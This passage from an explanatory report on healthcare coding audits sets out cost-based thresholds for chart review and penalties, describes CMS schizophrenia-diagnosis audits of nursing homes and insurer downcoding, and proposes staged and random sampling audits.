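If reading 60 charts costs $6,000 and would stop $60,000 of unjustified payments, the threshold is 10%. The earlier check, whose flags are right 46% of the time, passes, and so does the top-fifth rule at 20%. If the review cost $18,000, the threshold would be 30% and only the earlier check would pass. *H* should include harm to patients, such as treatment for a disease they don't have, as well as money. It should exclude harm that the review would not stop.

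The same reasoning gives a cut-off for the gap itself. Suppose honest hospitals have an average code-only share of 7% and inflating ones 13%, both with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and 5% of hospitals inflate codes. For the probability that a hospital is inflating codes to reach 10%, its result has to be about 2.1 times as likely under inflation as under honest coding. If both distributions are bell-shaped, that happens at a code-only share of 10.8%. If the review cost $18,000, the cut-off would rise to 12.2%. An auditor can start with rough estimates of these averages and improve them as audits produce results.

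A penalty needs stronger evidence than a review does. If a regulator or insurer penalises a site on the flag alone, every wrong flag costs an honest site *F*. The penalty is worthwhile only when *PH* > (1 − *P*)*F*, so *P* must exceed *F* / (*F* + *H*). If *F* is $100,000 and *H* is $60,000, the flag has to be right 63% of the time. A flag that is right 46% of the time would therefore justify a chart review but not a penalty.

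### When a penalty follows

*F* can be large in American nursing homes. A schizophrenia diagnosis excluded residents from the published antipsychotic rate, and in January 2023 CMS announced audits of homes whose data suggested that they were wrongly recording the diagnosis (CMS, 2023). LeadingAge says the audits are meant to target homes where unusually many residents were first diagnosed with schizophrenia after admission. This is a sensible flag because schizophrenia rarely begins in old age.

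A notice from Washington's social services department (DSHS) sets out the penalties. A home that fails has its overall quality rating and its long-stay quality rating cut to one star for six months, which lowers its overall star rating by one. Medicare also hides the home's short-stay quality rating for six months and its antipsychotic rate for 12 months.

The auditors read residents' records, but a failed audit doesn't prove that a diagnosis was false. LeadingAge's *CMS Shares Additional Information on Schizophrenia Audits* defines failure as diagnoses that "could not be verified". Medicare wants records that show symptoms over time and how the clinician ruled out other conditions, and it doesn't accept a symptom checklist as enough. A resident who developed schizophrenia in 1975 may have no such records. LeadingAge has heard that few homes pass, but it could not obtain pass rates, so nobody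 outside Medicare can tell how often the initial flag was right.

Homes could also admit errors and skip the audit in return for lesser penalties. McKnight's, a trade publication for long-term care, reported that these homes had to state that they had misdiagnosed schizophrenia, with no room to explain a high rate. So a home with a specialist psychiatric unit had to choose between an inaccurate confession and an audit it might fail because it lacked old records. A consultant told McKnight's that some clients who opted out of the audit received the full penalty anyway.

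Penalties also outlasted their stated terms. About a year and a half after the audits began, one formerly five-star provider said it had corrected everything immediately, but its quality rating was still one star more than a year later. A Medicare official replied that the agency restores ratings only when a home's later data show the expected changes. In Ohio, Medicare had also suppressed homes' antipsychotic rates for several quarters before the audit, and the state used those rates to set Medicaid payments. LeadingAge New York's *CMS to Lift Temporary Pause in Quality Measures Rating Adjustments* (2025) reports that Medicare later paused the rating cuts and resumed them in September 2025.

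The inspector general's findings leave little doubt that some homes deserved the penalties. But a regulator that imposes such penalties should publish how many flagged homes pass and give each one a date for a second review.

### Payment cuts without a chart

Cigna has automatically cut payments for high-level visits, a practice called downcoding. ICD10monitor's *Two New Issues, Added Confusion Regarding PEPPER* mentions that UnitedHealthcare decided to do the same with some emergency visits.

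Even if a hospital inflates a fifth of its high-level visits, an insurer that cuts payment for all of them underpays for the other four-fifths. The American Hospital Association gives no figures for how often insurers reverse such cuts on appeal. Reversal rates would be hard to interpret anyway, because hospitals choose which cuts to contest. If the cut is $30 and an appeal takes $50 of staff time, a hospital will often accept the cut even when it coded the visit correctly. A low number of appeals therefore doesn't show that the software is accurate.

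Hospitals may have little power to refuse these policies. Cheryl Ericson, who advises hospitals on coding, says in RACmonitor that most contracts let an insurer change its payment policy by sending a notice, and that a hospital accepts the change if it doesn't respond. She suspects that Aetna introduced its severity-based payment policy this way.

### From flag to correction

A staged response limits the harm from a wrong flag because the site faces no penalty until someone has read enough charts.

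1. **Data check.** The auditor looks for failed record linkage, missing results, changed definitions and other innocent causes. This takes a few days and no charts.
2. **Small sample.** If the gap remains, reviewers read about 60 randomly chosen charts, without seeing the proposed codes.
3. **Larger sample.** If the result is unclear, or money depends on the exact figure, they read about 400.
4. **Correction or suspension.** The site corrects the codes and repays what it owes. It turns off the tool's suggestions for that diagnosis, or the whole tool if several diagnoses are affected.

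The 95% score intervals show how precise each sample is:

| Unsupported codes in the sample | Interval with 60 charts | Interval with 400 charts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% to 6% | 0% to 1% |
| 10% | 5% to 20% | 7% to 13% |
| 30% | 20% to 43% | 26% to 35% |
| 50% | 38% to 62% | 45% to 55% |

A sample of 60 charts can separate a serious problem from a minor one, but it is too small to establish how much money is owed. Suppose the auditor tolerates unsupported codes in up to 20% of code-only patients. If five or fewer of the 60 are unsupported, the whole confidence interval is below 20% and the auditor can end the audit. If 19 or more are unsupported, the whole interval is above 20%, which justifies turning off the suggestions immediately. If the count is between six and 18, the auditor needs the larger sample.

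Reviewers should draw most of the charts from the code-only group. In the hypothetical network, a sample of 60 charts from all 5,500 coded patients would include only about 11 from the 1,000 code-only patients. If all 60 came from that group and 30 were unsupported, the estimate would be 500 false codes, with an interval from about 380 to 620. That range is 7% to 11% of all the network's codes for the disease, provided the codes with laboratory support are correct. Reviewers can test that assumption with a separate small sample of the laboratory-supported charts.

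Suspending the network's tool is also risky because it could mean missing patients who really have abnormal results. The tool coincided with better capture of about 216 such patients. A narrower remedy is to require a person to confirm each suggestion that lacks laboratory support.

### Random audits below the threshold

Auditors who review only flagged sites learn how many flags are right but not how many problems the check misses. In the example of 1,000 hospitals, the check misses 10 inflating hospitals among about 912 unflagged ones. An auditor who doesn't know this can estimate the number by reviewing a random 100 of the 912. If one of them has inflated codes, that suggests about nine such hospitals in the unflagged group, so the check caught roughly 40 of 49. But the interval for 1 in 100 runs from 0.2% to 5.4%, or about 2 to 50 hospitals, so the check could be catching anywhere from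 45% to 96% of the inflating hospitals. Repeating the random audits every year would narrow the range.

The cost rule alone doesn't justify these reviews, because the chance that an unflagged hospital is inflating its codes is only 1%, well below the 10% threshold. But the reviews test the check, including whether the values of *P* used to set the threshold were right. They also discourage hospitals and vendors from keeping results just below a published limit. If a hospital knows that reviews begin at a code-only share of 10.8%, it can tune its tool to produce 10.5%.

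Sampling can also reveal errors that are too widespread to show up as outliers. The *Senior Care Policy Brief* (2026) from LTCCC, a group that campaigns for nursing-home residents, reports on a federal audit of the payroll-based staffing data behind homes' star ratings. Nearly half of the sampled records contained registered-nurse hours that payroll or other documents didn't support. The auditors estimated that homes had reported about 938,000 of these unsupported hours in one month of 2024. When so many homes over-report, comparing each home with the average will miss most of them. The audit also found that Medicare had not made sure homes fixed problems found in earlier reviews, so sites that have already been through a correction should stay in the random sample.
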